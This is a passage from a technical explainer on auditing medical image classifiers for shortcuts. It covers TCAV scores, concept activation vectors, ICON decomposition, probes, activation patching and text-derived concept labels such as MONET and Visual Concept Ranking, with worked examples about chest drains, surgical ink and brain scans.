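Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. For image A, a step of 0.1 along the CAV would raise the logit by about 0.08. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so it would still be 0.75 if every derivative were a hundred times smaller. A high TCAV score therefore shows that a small step along the CAV would raise the logit for most of the images, though possibly by very little.

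The derivative also describes the effect of only a very small change in the activation. In this example, the concept shifts the average activation by 2, and the gradient may change over that distance. TCAV therefore estimates reliance from the model's local behaviour, without adding a drain to an image.

### Why a late layer can only score 0 or 1

In many image classifiers, only average pooling (averaging over positions) and one linear step follow the last convolutional layer. The logit is then *w*·*a* + *b*, where *a* is the averaged activation, and its gradient is the same for every image. If *w* were (0.4, 0.2), all four images in the example would have a derivative of 0.4, and the score would be 1. If *w* were (−0.1, 0.6), all four would have a derivative of −0.1, and the score would be 0. Any other CAV would also give a score of either 0 or 1.

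*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that when everything after the layer is linear, the score is 1 if *w*·*v* > 0 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the test images.

In the last layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, the melanoma audit found that each CAV pointed towards melanoma either for all images or for none. Averaging over many runs can still produce a value such as 0.7, but this means that 70% of the CAVs pointed towards melanoma for all images, not that a typical CAV did so for 70% of images. Several concepts may also tie at the maximum score. The audit broke such ties with the average cosine between the gradient and the CAV, which keeps some of the information missing from the score.

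Aslam and colleagues use the same fact to save computing time. They replace the gradient of every test image with a single product, *w*·*v*, and propose using the result in place of scores from any of the last few layers. Those layers' scores were mostly within 0.25 of the score just before the final linear step. Some of that agreement is automatic, because in ResNet-50 only pooling separates the last block from that step, so the two layers must agree if both use the difference of averages and the same images. In DenseNet-121, agreement for skin images at one nearby layer was only 0.548, where 1 means identical scores.

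An earlier layer avoids the problem, but the concept may be harder to detect there. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could separate colours at almost any depth, whereas objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. Scores from different layers can also conflict. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compared eight late layers of a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, using a consistency score that drops when significant results differ in the direction of the effect. The average score was 0.868, but 13 of the 96 concept-class pairs scored below 0.5. An audit that reports a single layer could miss a contradictory result from another.

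### The first medical use

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, a sight-threatening eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

For grade 4, the signs doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores, and a sign with no diagnostic value had a low one. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a type of lesion more typical of grade 2. The model also often graded mild cases as grade 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those lesions less weight for grade 1.

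That is a useful lead, but the evidence is limited. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that the lesions raise the grade 1 logit, which by itself would favour grade 1. They could cause over-grading only if they raised the grade 2 logit even more, which the grade 1 score doesn't measure. One expert judged the results, and the team did not alter any lesions to check their effect on the output.

Kim and colleagues list laser scars among the diagnostic concepts, but the scars are signs of treatment, like a chest drain. TCAV can provide evidence that a model responds to them, but a clinician has to decide whether it should.

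### Other ways to represent a concept

In the original method, the CAV can point in the wrong direction even when the classifier separates the images perfectly. Suppose the first number in the activation contains the concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its CAV points along (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image moves the activation along (1, 0). With this CAV, images C and D in the worked example both have negative derivatives, so the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and an auditor would read a score of 0.5 as no effect.

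*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes pattern-based CAVs to avoid this. The method models the activations *a* from the label *t*, rather than the label from the activations, which gives *v* = cov(*a*, *t*)/var(*t*). When the label is either "present" or "absent", this reduces to the difference of means in the worked example.

To find out whether classifiers or pattern-based CAVs come closer to a concept's true direction, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to skin images and brightened X-rays of children's hands. They derived the true direction by comparing each image's activations with and without the change. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to it at every convolutional layer of the network tested, but classifiers were better at separating the two sets of images. The researchers therefore consider classifiers the better choice for detecting whether an image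 contains a concept. In practice, a linear probe is suited to testing whether a model encodes a concept, and the difference of means to testing whether the model relies on it.

The difference of means still includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, so it doesn't separate drains from the cues that accompany them.

Some concepts vary by degree, such as the size of cell nuclei or the texture of tissue under a microscope. For these, *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) fits a linear regression from the activations to the measured value. The resulting vector points towards higher values of the concept, and the directional derivative along it shows whether an increase in the concept raises or lowers the model's output. The method suits properties that software can measure, such as contrast.

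A single direction may also be too simple to represent a concept. Ink marks of different colours, for example, might shift the activations in different ways. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022. A non-linear classifier marks out the part of the activation space that contains the concept, so the concept no longer has to lie on one side of a flat boundary. However, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of random images, rather than linearly as with ordinary CAVs, and a region has no single direction along which to take the derivative.

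### More random images help only up to a point

Unlabelled images are usually plentiful, so an auditor can easily add random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, with a fixed concept set, the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. Their experiments with 10 to 300 random images per run confirmed the trend. According to the curves they fitted for one layer of a ResNet-50, going from 20 to 100 random images cut the variance by 78% for the difference of means and by 64% for a logistic regression classifier. An exact 1/*N* law would give 80%.

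The TCAV score stabilises less as random images are added. For the same layer with logistic regression, the fitted curve implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 with 20 random images and 0.04 with 100, and extending the curve to 500 barely changes the result. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau to images whose derivative is close to zero, since a tiny change in the CAV can flip the derivative's sign. Because all test images share the same CAV, many signs can flip together, so testing more patients doesn't average the error away.

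Those experiments used stripes, zigzags and dots, which are easy to see. Results for skin lesions are much noisier. Aslam and colleagues represented each of eight dermoscopic concepts with 70 images and tested three networks. With the usual classifier, the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.25 to 0.31, so a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.4 in the next would not be unusual. Using the difference of means instead reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.23. These figures are for late layers, including some where every run scores either 0 or 1, which probably accounts for some of the spread.

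Adding random images also doesn't reduce the error from the concept set. If the CAV is a difference of means and both sets have the same spread *V*, its total variance is roughly *V*/*M* + *V*/*N*, where *M* is the number of concept images and *N* is the number of random images. With 20 of each, the variance is 0.1*V*. Even unlimited random images would only halve it, to 0.05*V*. The CAV would then look very stable from run to run, but its direction would still depend on which 20 concept images the auditor happened to have.

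Wenkmann and Garreau also found that using more concept images generally made the CAV and the derivatives more stable, but the effect on the TCAV score was again less predictable.

### Average many runs or smooth one?

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability to counting the signs of the derivatives. If a concept has no effect on an image, estimates of the derivative scatter around zero. A better CAV narrows the scatter, but each estimate still has a 50% chance of being positive.

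Their remedy replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function. Each image contributes Φ(*S*/*τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *τ* is the standard error of that image's derivative. Strong effects still contribute almost 0 or 1, and uncertain ones contribute values in between. If *τ* were 0.2 for all four images in the worked example, image C would contribute 0.31 instead of 0, image D would contribute 0.93 instead of 1, and the overall score would be 0.81.

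This version is better calibrated, but it only partly solves the problem. Under the paper's model, the smooth score for an image on which the concept has no effect is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many images are used to compute the CAV. Its standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for the sign. A smaller multiplier inside Φ makes the score vary less but pulls it towards 0.5.

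Given a fixed number of images, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them across several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance falls as the number of runs increases. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend computing a single CAV from all the images, because smaller batches give noisier CAVs. For example, if the concept has a weak positive effect on an image, one-tenth as large as the noise from a single example, one CAV from 100 examples gets the sign right 84% of the time. Five CAVs from 20 examples each give an average score of 0.67, which varies less but understates the effect.

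Much of the disagreement disappears when only the concept labels are scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau split the random images and reuse the full concept set in every run, whereas Schnoor and colleagues analyse splitting both sets. An auditor with few labelled images can use all of them in every run and draw a large new batch of random images each time. This reduces accuracy only slightly, although the error from the small concept set remains.

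### What to expect from 20, 100 or 500 labelled images

The number of labelled images an audit needs depends on how strongly the concept shows up in the activations, so there is no general formula for it. The table shows an example that assumes an unlimited supply of random images.

| Labelled concept images | Typical angle between the estimated and true directions | Chance of the correct sign for a weak effect | Chance of a positive sign for no effect |
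|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45° | 67% | 50% |
| 100 | 24° | 84% | 50% |
| 500 | 11° | 99% | 50% |

The angles are calculated assuming that the concept images' variance, summed over all the numbers in the activation, is 20 times the squared length of the shift that the concept causes. The signs are calculated from the model of Schnoor and colleagues, with the same weak effect as before. The more a concept stands out, the fewer images it would need. Even a small angle can change the score. In the worked example, tilting the CAV by 10° towards the second axis would make image C's derivative positive and raise the score from 0.75 to 1.

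With 20 concept images, TCAV is best for raising suspicions about conspicuous cues, such as coloured patches. Kim and colleagues got a plausible result with 30 images per concept, finding that arms mattered to a model's dumbbell predictions, but arms are far easier to recognise than most clinical signs. Checking the CAV is also difficult, because holding out one image for every three used in training, as Kim and colleagues did, leaves only five concept images for the check. A score near 0.5 would be very weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

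A set of about 100 concept images is in line with current research practice. The melanoma audit used sets of 60 or 100 images, but the skin results of Aslam and colleagues show that single runs at this scale can still be erratic. The difference of means is the safer choice at this scale, and the auditor should report both the average and the spread across runs. The auditor can also split the concept images into two halves of 50, the minimum that Daneshjou and colleagues adopted for SkinCon, and compute a CAV from each. If the results differ, the concept set is too small or too mixed, a problem that new batches of random images would not reveal.

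With 500 images, sampling error in the direction should be small for most visible concepts, although this is an extrapolation. Chest drains are one of the few medical concepts with enough public labels for a set this large. Scores for concepts with almost no effect could still change from run to run, so the auditor should look at the size of the derivatives as well as their signs. The quality of the examples also becomes more important than their number. Wenkmann and Garreau caution that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. If nearly all 500 X-rays of drains also showed ECG wires, the estimated direction would be very stable but wrong.

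## Does a model use every concept it encodes?

No, a network can encode a lot of information about a patient that has almost no effect on its predictions. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues still considered it unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some direct medical evidence in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of six foundation models to detect ten findings, using 230,697 chest X-rays from one US hospital. They then removed the part of the activations that a linear model could predict from a patient characteristic, retrained the classifiers and measured how far their AUC fell. A linear probe could read a patient's sex from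 the activations with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with a probe AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 characteristics.

These drops measure reliance only indirectly. A small non-linear network could still read sex from the altered activations with an AUC of 0.97. Retraining also lets a classifier replace the missing information with something correlated, so a tiny drop shows that a classifier can do without sex, but the original one may still have used it. The researchers call the measure associational. The drops are still good evidence that an auditor can't rank concepts by how well a probe reads them.

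### Why a correlated concept looks important

Suppose *L* measures how visible the lung's edge is on an X-ray and *D* measures how visible a chest drain is. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation in the auditing dataset is 0.8. The model outputs 2*L*, so it does not use *D*.

An auditor with only drain labels might regress the output on *D*. The slope would be

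cov(2*L*, *D*)/var(*D*) = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

and the drain would seem to matter a great deal. A regression on both variables gives 2 for *L* and 0 for *D*, which is correct. Statisticians call the error in the first regression omitted-variable bias.

The slope of 1.6 depends on the dataset as well as the model. At a hospital where the correlation was 0.3, the same model would produce a slope of 0.6.

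Probes and CAVs can both pick up a correlated concept instead of the intended one. If a layer encoded only *L*, a probe could still explain 64% of the variation in *D* (0.8 squared). A drain CAV for that layer would point towards higher *L*, and a step along it would raise the output for every image, giving a TCAV score of 1. TCAV tests how the direction affects the output, but it can't show that the direction represents *L* rather than *D*.

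Including *L* in the regression would fix this, but *L* is often unlabelled, so the diagnosis, *Y*, is usually used instead. Suppose *Y* has a correlation of 0.9 with *L* and is related to drains only through *L*, so that its correlation with *D* is 0.72. Regressing the output on *D* and *Y* then gives a coefficient of 0.63 for the drain. That is much lower than 1.6, but it should be zero because the model doesn't use drains.

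### How ICON divides up a layer

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes analysing all the concepts together. ICON (independent canonical concepts) estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis.

ICON starts from two tables with one row per image. *H* contains the layer's activations, and *C* contains the concept labels, with the diagnosis as an extra column. After standardising both, ICON uses partial least squares to find unit-length weights *u* and *v* that maximise the covariance between a mix of activations, *Hu*, and a mix of concepts, *Cv*. It subtracts what each mix explains from its own table and searches the remainder for another pair, stopping when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The activation mixes are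 uncorrelated with each other, so the variance they explain adds up.

One mix may contain several correlated concepts, such as drains and pneumothorax, so ICON has to divide the credit. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in the mix, then adds them to a regression one at a time. Each concept receives only the variance that the concepts before it did not explain. Any shared variance therefore goes to the concept with the larger weight. Adding up the results over all pairs gives

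sum of the importance scores + unexplained share = 1

In the pneumothorax example with labels for only *D* and *Y*, ICON would assign 81% of the output's variance to the diagnosis and about 5% to the drain, leaving 14% unexplained. The drain alone would explain 64%.

### Tests where the answer is known

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small pictures of coloured shapes. Because they controlled what caused what, they could calculate each concept's true importance at each layer of a network. They trained 90 networks and gave every method 500 images labelled for 30 concepts. Those 30 came from a pool of 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the pictures.

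At the penultimate layer, ICON's error was 0.22, meaning that it assigned 22% of the total importance to the wrong concepts. The best of seven other methods was partial R², which counts only the variance that no other concept can explain. Its error was 0.39. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes' scores for the irrelevant ones grew at least eightfold, while ICON's hardly changed.

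At the logit, however, partial R² was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. This result deserves more weight because reliance concerns the model's output, whereas importance at an inner layer is a concept's share of that layer's variance. In the penultimate layer, 32% to 46% of the true importance belonged to concepts visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the outcome, compared with 1% to 2% at the logit. Even a perfectly accurate estimate at an inner layer would therefore assign importance to concepts that the model later discards. Rane and colleagues recommend tracing each concept through several layers rather than examining only one.

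They also tested ICON on ISIC 2019, a public set of dermoscopy images. They made ten versions of the dataset, with a microscope-lens artefact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each. The artefact accounted for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy in the altered version with the fewest artefacts and 7.0 points in the version with the most. At the logit, the artefact's share of the importance that ICON divides among the supplied concepts and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43%.

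To check for false alarms, the researchers audited the network that had trained without the artefact, using images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's reached 12%. They then added timestamps, which no network had seen in training, to images that already contained the microscope artefact. ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while the TCAV-based score ranged from 0.5% to 11% across auditing datasets.

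These checks assume that a model can't rely on an object it never saw in training, which isn't quite a safe assumption. For example, the skin classifier that Nauta and colleagues retrained still responded badly to coloured patches it had never seen. Comparing the clean network's outputs for the same images with and without the artefact would show whether the true answer was zero.

### Two brain scan models

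Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to models whose reasoning was unknown, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network distinguished middle-aged and older binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the variance in the network's logit to sex than to any other concept, and binge drinking itself explained almost no additional variance. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to binge drinking and several health measures too, so its result was hard to interpret.

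The researchers then trained a new network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing seems to have come from the link with sex. The remaining 3.3 points could reflect a weak trace of drinking in the brain or another correlated cue.

The second network predicted people's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to actual age and under 1% to other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained. The linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, which is to be expected because older people are more likely to be retired.

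The team followed up eight concepts that either method had ranked highly. For six, the team could assemble a group of people in which the concept was unrelated to age. The average error in these groups was within 0.07 years of the average error in matched control groups, so the model was probably not using any of the six as a substitute for age.

A more sensitive test checked whether the predictions still varied with each concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. They did for scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking alcohol, which were ICON's top three. None of the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly was statistically significant, though household income came fairly close. This supports ICON's ranking, but the test detects only statistical dependence. A scan date isn't visible in a brain, so it is presumably a proxy for something else, such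 as a change in the scanner's settings.

### Where ICON can mislead

The rule for dividing shared variance can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the pneumothorax model outputs 1.1*L* + 0.9*D*, so the drain matters nearly as much as the lung's edge. If the correlation is still 0.8 and both concepts have labels, ICON would assign 92% of the output's variance to the lung's edge and 8% to the drain. Swapping the two weights would give the drain 92%. Rane and colleagues present the rule as a convention that reduces false alarms. An auditor may worry more about missing a dangerous shortcut, and should therefore also run partial R² or an ordinary regression.

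ICON also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly, and it can't discover a concept that nobody supplied. Either problem can increase the unexplained share of variance, and ICON doesn't distinguish between them. In the skin networks, ICON left about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer unexplained. Much of that variance may have been ordinary information about the lesions, but it could also have included an unlabelled shortcut.

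ICON also needs more labelling than the figure of 250 images suggests. Each image needs a label for every concept, so 30 concepts would require 7,500 labels. UK Biobank already had most of this information, but someone would have to look for drains, wires and markers on X-rays. TCAV can use a separate, smaller set of images for each concept. The simulated concepts were also fairly common. If only 2% of X-rays showed a drain, a random sample of 250 would contain about five X-rays with drains.

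### The MedCLIP probes

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* studies MedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images, on chest X-rays with and without drains. The researchers froze its image encoder, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one after the final pooling step. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax, not drains. The last probe's AUC on ChestX-ray14 was 0.839 overall, 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without them.

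That gap is far smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an earlier network, but it isn't very reassuring because the MedCLIP study also split the images without a pneumothorax by drain status. If each AUC compares only images with the same drain status, adding a fixed amount to the logit of every image with a drain would change neither AUC, so a strong drain shortcut could go unnoticed.

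The researchers also measured confidence at each depth as the distance of the output from 0.5, the definition used in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. Confidence was low in all groups until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the rest. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

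They interpret the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut because, in the earlier study, small inserted squares affected a network's later layers, while noise spread across the image affected earlier ones. But the lung's edge is also a localised feature, so a model that relied on it instead of a shortcut might show the same late rise. Confidence also measures only the distance from 0.5, so outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a confidence of 0.3. Higher confidence for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax could therefore mean more false alarms or correct outputs closer to 0.

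The drain labels are another weakness. People had labelled drains only on images with a pneumothorax, so the researchers used another network's labels for the rest. They inspected five of those images, and in three the network had missed a visible drain. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the network also marked 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax as containing a drain, which seems high and may mean it confused drains with other tubes.

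The study shows that MedCLIP's features support a fairly accurate but poorly calibrated pneumothorax classifier, and that the classifier's confidence develops late in the encoder. The results are consistent with the classifier using chest drains as a shortcut, but they don't establish this because nobody changed a drain in an image and checked the output.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching is a more direct test of what a network uses. It replaces part of one image's activations with the corresponding part from another image, then runs the remaining layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied it to a vision transformer that counted black shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle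 layers, the probe was less accurate, yet replacing a single object's activation could change the answer from 1 to 2. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a concept.

If patching a concept's activations has no effect, that does not prove the model ignores the concept. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took images of birds and cars and removed a background or object that influenced the classifier. They then replaced the original image's activations at that location with those from the altered version. This typically undid much of the cue's influence only up to a point 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the information had spread beyond its original location. An auditor who patched only the drain's position in a late layer could therefore wrongly clear a model that relied on drains.

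In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) compared a network trained with a shortcut to one trained without it, using a general vision benchmark rather than medical images. An automated method found visual patterns associated with the shortcut in the first network. The second network still separated the same patterns, and they became predictive again when the researchers restored the shortcut's link with the labels in the data. Finding a pattern in the activations therefore does not show that a network learned the shortcut. Weakening the patterns also changed how much predictions relied on them, a kind of evidence that a probe can't provide.

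### What each method still needs

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a concept is to change only that concept in the image and measure how the output changes. The table lists what the other methods need before they can support a causal claim.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The concept can be read from the layer | Change the concept in the image or the activations and measure the output |
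| TCAV | A small step along the estimated direction raises the output | Check for correlated concepts, then change the concept in the image |
| ICON | The concept explains variance that stronger concepts do not | Test on data where the concept and diagnosis are unrelated, then change the concept |
| Confidence by layer | Outputs move away from 0.5 at a certain depth | Check the concept labels, then compare outputs with and without the concept |
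| Removing a concept and retraining | A new classifier performs worse without it | Repeat on matched patients, then change the concept for the original model |
| Activation patching | The replaced activations influence the output | Confirm that the two images differ only in the concept, and try several layers |

A developer who can retrain the model can also vary how strongly it encodes a patient attribute and check whether its fairness changes, as described in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. This method tests a family of models, so it provides less evidence about the particular one that a hospital might buy.

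Matching patients matters because removing a concept can also remove real signs of disease. Ageing and glaucoma both alter the optic disc, for example, so deleting information about age may delete some information about glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removed age and sex from the activations of foundation models, and the AUC for disease fell in all 12 settings. Sharma then paired people with and without the disease who were of similar age and, where numbers allowed, the same sex. If a model had used age or sex as a shortcut, removing them should no longer lower the AUC in the matched group, whereas some of the drop should remain if age or sex shared visual signs with the disease.

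On PAPILA, a collection of retinal photographs, removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09, but the loss disappeared after matching by age. That result is based on only 79 pairs. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a small loss remained after matching by age and disappeared only when Sharma also matched by sex, so an auditor who matched only by age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology.

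The same approach could work for chest drains, by comparing people with and without a pneumothorax who have the same drain status. This would require reliable drain labels for both groups.

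## Can concept labels be obtained without experts?

Software can label many concepts well enough to start an audit, especially visible objects such as chest drains and ink marks, but people still have to check what in the image triggers each label. One approach uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, to label images for concepts that the auditor names. Another searches the audited model for patterns, then names them.

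### Scoring an image against a phrase

Most of these labels come from models built like CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers *u*, and another turns a phrase into a list *t* of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists for an image and its own caption point in similar directions, while those for mismatched pairs do not. The model can then score any image against any phrase with the cosine similarity

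*s* = *u*·*t* / (|*u*| |*t*|)

which ranges from −1 to 1. A higher score suggests that the phrase fits the image better, but there is no natural cut-off above which a concept counts as present.

MONET (Medical Concept Retriever) is a version of CLIP for dermatology, fine-tuned on 105,550 skin images with text, about half from research articles and half from 55 medical textbooks. To score an image for redness (erythema), MONET compares it with phrases such as "this is a skin image of erythema" and with the same phrases without the concept. The second comparison cancels out the effect of the wording.

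No dermatologist labelled concepts for this training, but the developers still had to remove graphs, X-rays and other irrelevant figures taken from the research articles. They sorted the figures into 400 groups and looked at 50 samples from each. They did this three times, for a total of up to 60,000 images. They didn't need medical training to tell skin photographs from graphs.

The developers tested MONET on 1,645 photographs with expert labels from SkinCon, using the 21 concepts with at least 30 examples. MONET's average AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for both CLIP and a network trained on SkinCon's own labels.

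An AUC of 0.766 is still modest for building a concept set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a concept, and the scores of images with and without it follow bell curves of equal width. At that AUC, only about 12 of the 50 highest-scoring images would show the concept. Taking the top 50 from 70,000 images would raise the number to about 29, but those would be only the most obvious examples.

Random labelling mistakes mainly increase the number of images the auditor needs. They shrink the difference between the average activations of the two sets but don't change its direction. If 24% of one set and 4% of the other show the concept, the difference is a fifth of what it would be with perfect labels, and estimating its direction equally well takes about 25 times as many images. That may be practical when the labels are free. Systematic mistakes are worse because adding images doesn't correct them.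 If the labelling model tends to mistake ink for bleeding, the concept activation vector (CAV) for bleeding will point partly towards ink.

### Auditing data and models with MONET

MONET can also compare two groups of images. It averages the number lists of each group, subtracts one average from the other and takes the dot product of the difference with each concept's list. The developers compared 10,091 malignant and 61,151 benign images from the ISIC archive this way. Ulcers and erosions were more typical of the malignant images, which makes medical sense. Orange stickers were more typical of the benign ones, because dermatologists had used them mainly on children, whose lesions are mostly benign.

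Unexpectedly, redness was associated with malignancy in the archive's images from a Barcelona hospital but with benign lesions in those from a Vienna hospital. The developers trained a model on the Vienna images, and its AUC was 0.885 there but 0.707 in Barcelona. To find out why, they grouped similar Barcelona images, compared each group on which the model did badly with the most similar group on which it did well, and used MONET to list the concepts that distinguished the two. Several lists included shades of red, and in one of the
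poorly classified groups with such a list, the model had called 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign. This is consistent with the model relying on colour as a shortcut, but the developers did not change the redness of any image to see whether the model's output changed.

In a test on models with a planted shortcut, the method ranked the right concept first in at least one group's list 59% of the time and in the top three 89% of the time. These figures are high partly because each model produced about 20 lists. If every list were a random draw from SkinCon's 48 concepts, the right one would come first at least once 34% of the time and reach the top three 72% of the time. CLIP's results, 27% and 66%, were no better than chance.

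### From phrases to concept activation vectors

MONET's scores describe images, but to test what another model relies on, an auditor needs a concept direction in that model's activations. Two methods developed on everyday photographs obtain such a direction from text.

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) train a single linear layer to translate a model's activations *f*(*x*) into CLIP's image embeddings *u*(*x*). They fit the layer by minimising the average of |*W*ᵀ*f*(*x*) + *b* − *u*(*x*)|² over images that need no concept labels. Because (*W*ᵀ*f*(*x*))·*t* = *f*(*x*)·(*Wt*), a phrase with CLIP text embedding *t* corresponds to the direction *Wt* in the original model. After training, adding a concept requires only a new phrase.

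*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) trains the CAV itself so that its cosine similarity with each image's activation matches CLIP's similarity between that image and the phrase describing the concept. The method first rescales CLIP's similarities, because the two models' similarities have different averages and spreads. The full version still needs some labels, because one refinement uses example images of the concept to weight the training images.

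### Visual Concept Ranking

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that give written answers to questions about images. Its method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), can test the 20,000 most common English words along with medical terms, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance.

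A CLIP-type model first scores every image *i* against every word *k*, which gives a table of scores *y*ᵢₖ. VCR then records the audited model's activation *a*ᵢ for each image and finds the weights *w* that best predict a word's scores from the activations, by minimising

Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ·*w* − *y*ᵢₖ)² + λ|*w*|²

This is ridge regression. The last term penalises large weights. Without it there would be no unique solution, because each activation contains thousands of numbers and there are only hundreds of images. Scaling the weights to length 1 gives the CAV *v*ₖ.

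VCR next takes the logarithm of the probability that the model will answer "malignant", *S*, and averages its directional derivative over all *N* images:

ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(*a*ᵢ)·*v*ₖ

ψₖ reflects both the sign and the size of the effect, whereas a TCAV score reflects only the sign. VCR repeats the procedure on resampled sets of images and uses a t-test to check whether the average ψₖ differs from zero. Testing thousands of words at *p* < 0.05 would produce many false positives, so VCR requires *p* < 0.05/*K* for *K* words, which is 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

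This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because more resampling lowers *p* without adding any new patients. Suppose the resampled scores for a word average only one standard deviation from zero, which is ordinarily weak evidence. The t-statistic would be 5 with 25 resampled sets and 10 with 100, so the word would pass easily. Like a classifier, ridge regression predicts the concept from the activations, so it also has the weakness that pattern-based CAVs were designed to fix.

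### How VCR did when the answer was known

Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned the openly available model OpenFlamingo-4B on simple pictures with eight pairs of features, such as red/green and square/circle. They varied how strongly each feature predicted the label. They measured each feature's true effect by comparing the model's average output for pictures with and without it, using a test set that contained every combination of features equally often.

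Across 800 results, the correlation between VCR scores and true effects was 0.53. It exceeded 0.6 for six of the pairs, but the two that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom) showed no significant positive correlation. VCR would therefore be a poor way to test whether a model relies on the height of a patient's shoulders in an X-ray, which is one of the cues that DeGrave and colleagues found in COVID-19 detectors.

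The team also chose some of the words after seeing the results. The expected names for "empty or filled" and "striped or solid" were not significant, so the researchers replaced them with words that had ranked highly, using "loops" and "spots" for the first pair and "bars" and "cube" for the second. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't choose words this way. Simply correlating CLIP's scores with the model's outputs also matched the true effects slightly better than VCR did.

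VCR's advantage appeared when the audit images differed from the training images. The researchers trained models on images in which a feature usually accompanied the negative label, then audited them on images in which it usually accompanied the positive one. VCR got the direction of that feature's effect right in 92% of 60 tests, compared with 18% for the correlation. The set-up was designed to make a correlation give the wrong answer, but something similar could easily happen in practice. A hospital might audit a purchased pneumothorax model on its own X-rays, in which drains and pneumothorax are closely linked, when the two were not closely linked in the training data.

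### When the name is wrong

A highly ranked word may not describe what the model responds to. On skin photographs, "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) and "tattoo" were among the words that raised the malignancy score of OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. The images that scored highest for both words showed blue or purple surgical ink. Someone reading only the word list could have taken "purpura" for a medical sign and missed the model's reliance on ink.

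To confirm that ink affected the malignancy score, Janizek and colleagues added purple dots to generated images of skin without lesions. The dots raised the score, though not for every combination of skin type and prompt. In the larger OpenFlamingo-4B, "hair" lowered the score, but the top images for "hair" specifically showed scalps. Generated images with a scalp in the background also scored lower than those of plain skin. In a test on chest X-rays, the label "wiring" was a better match for its top images, which showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads.

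### When the labelling model has the same blind spot

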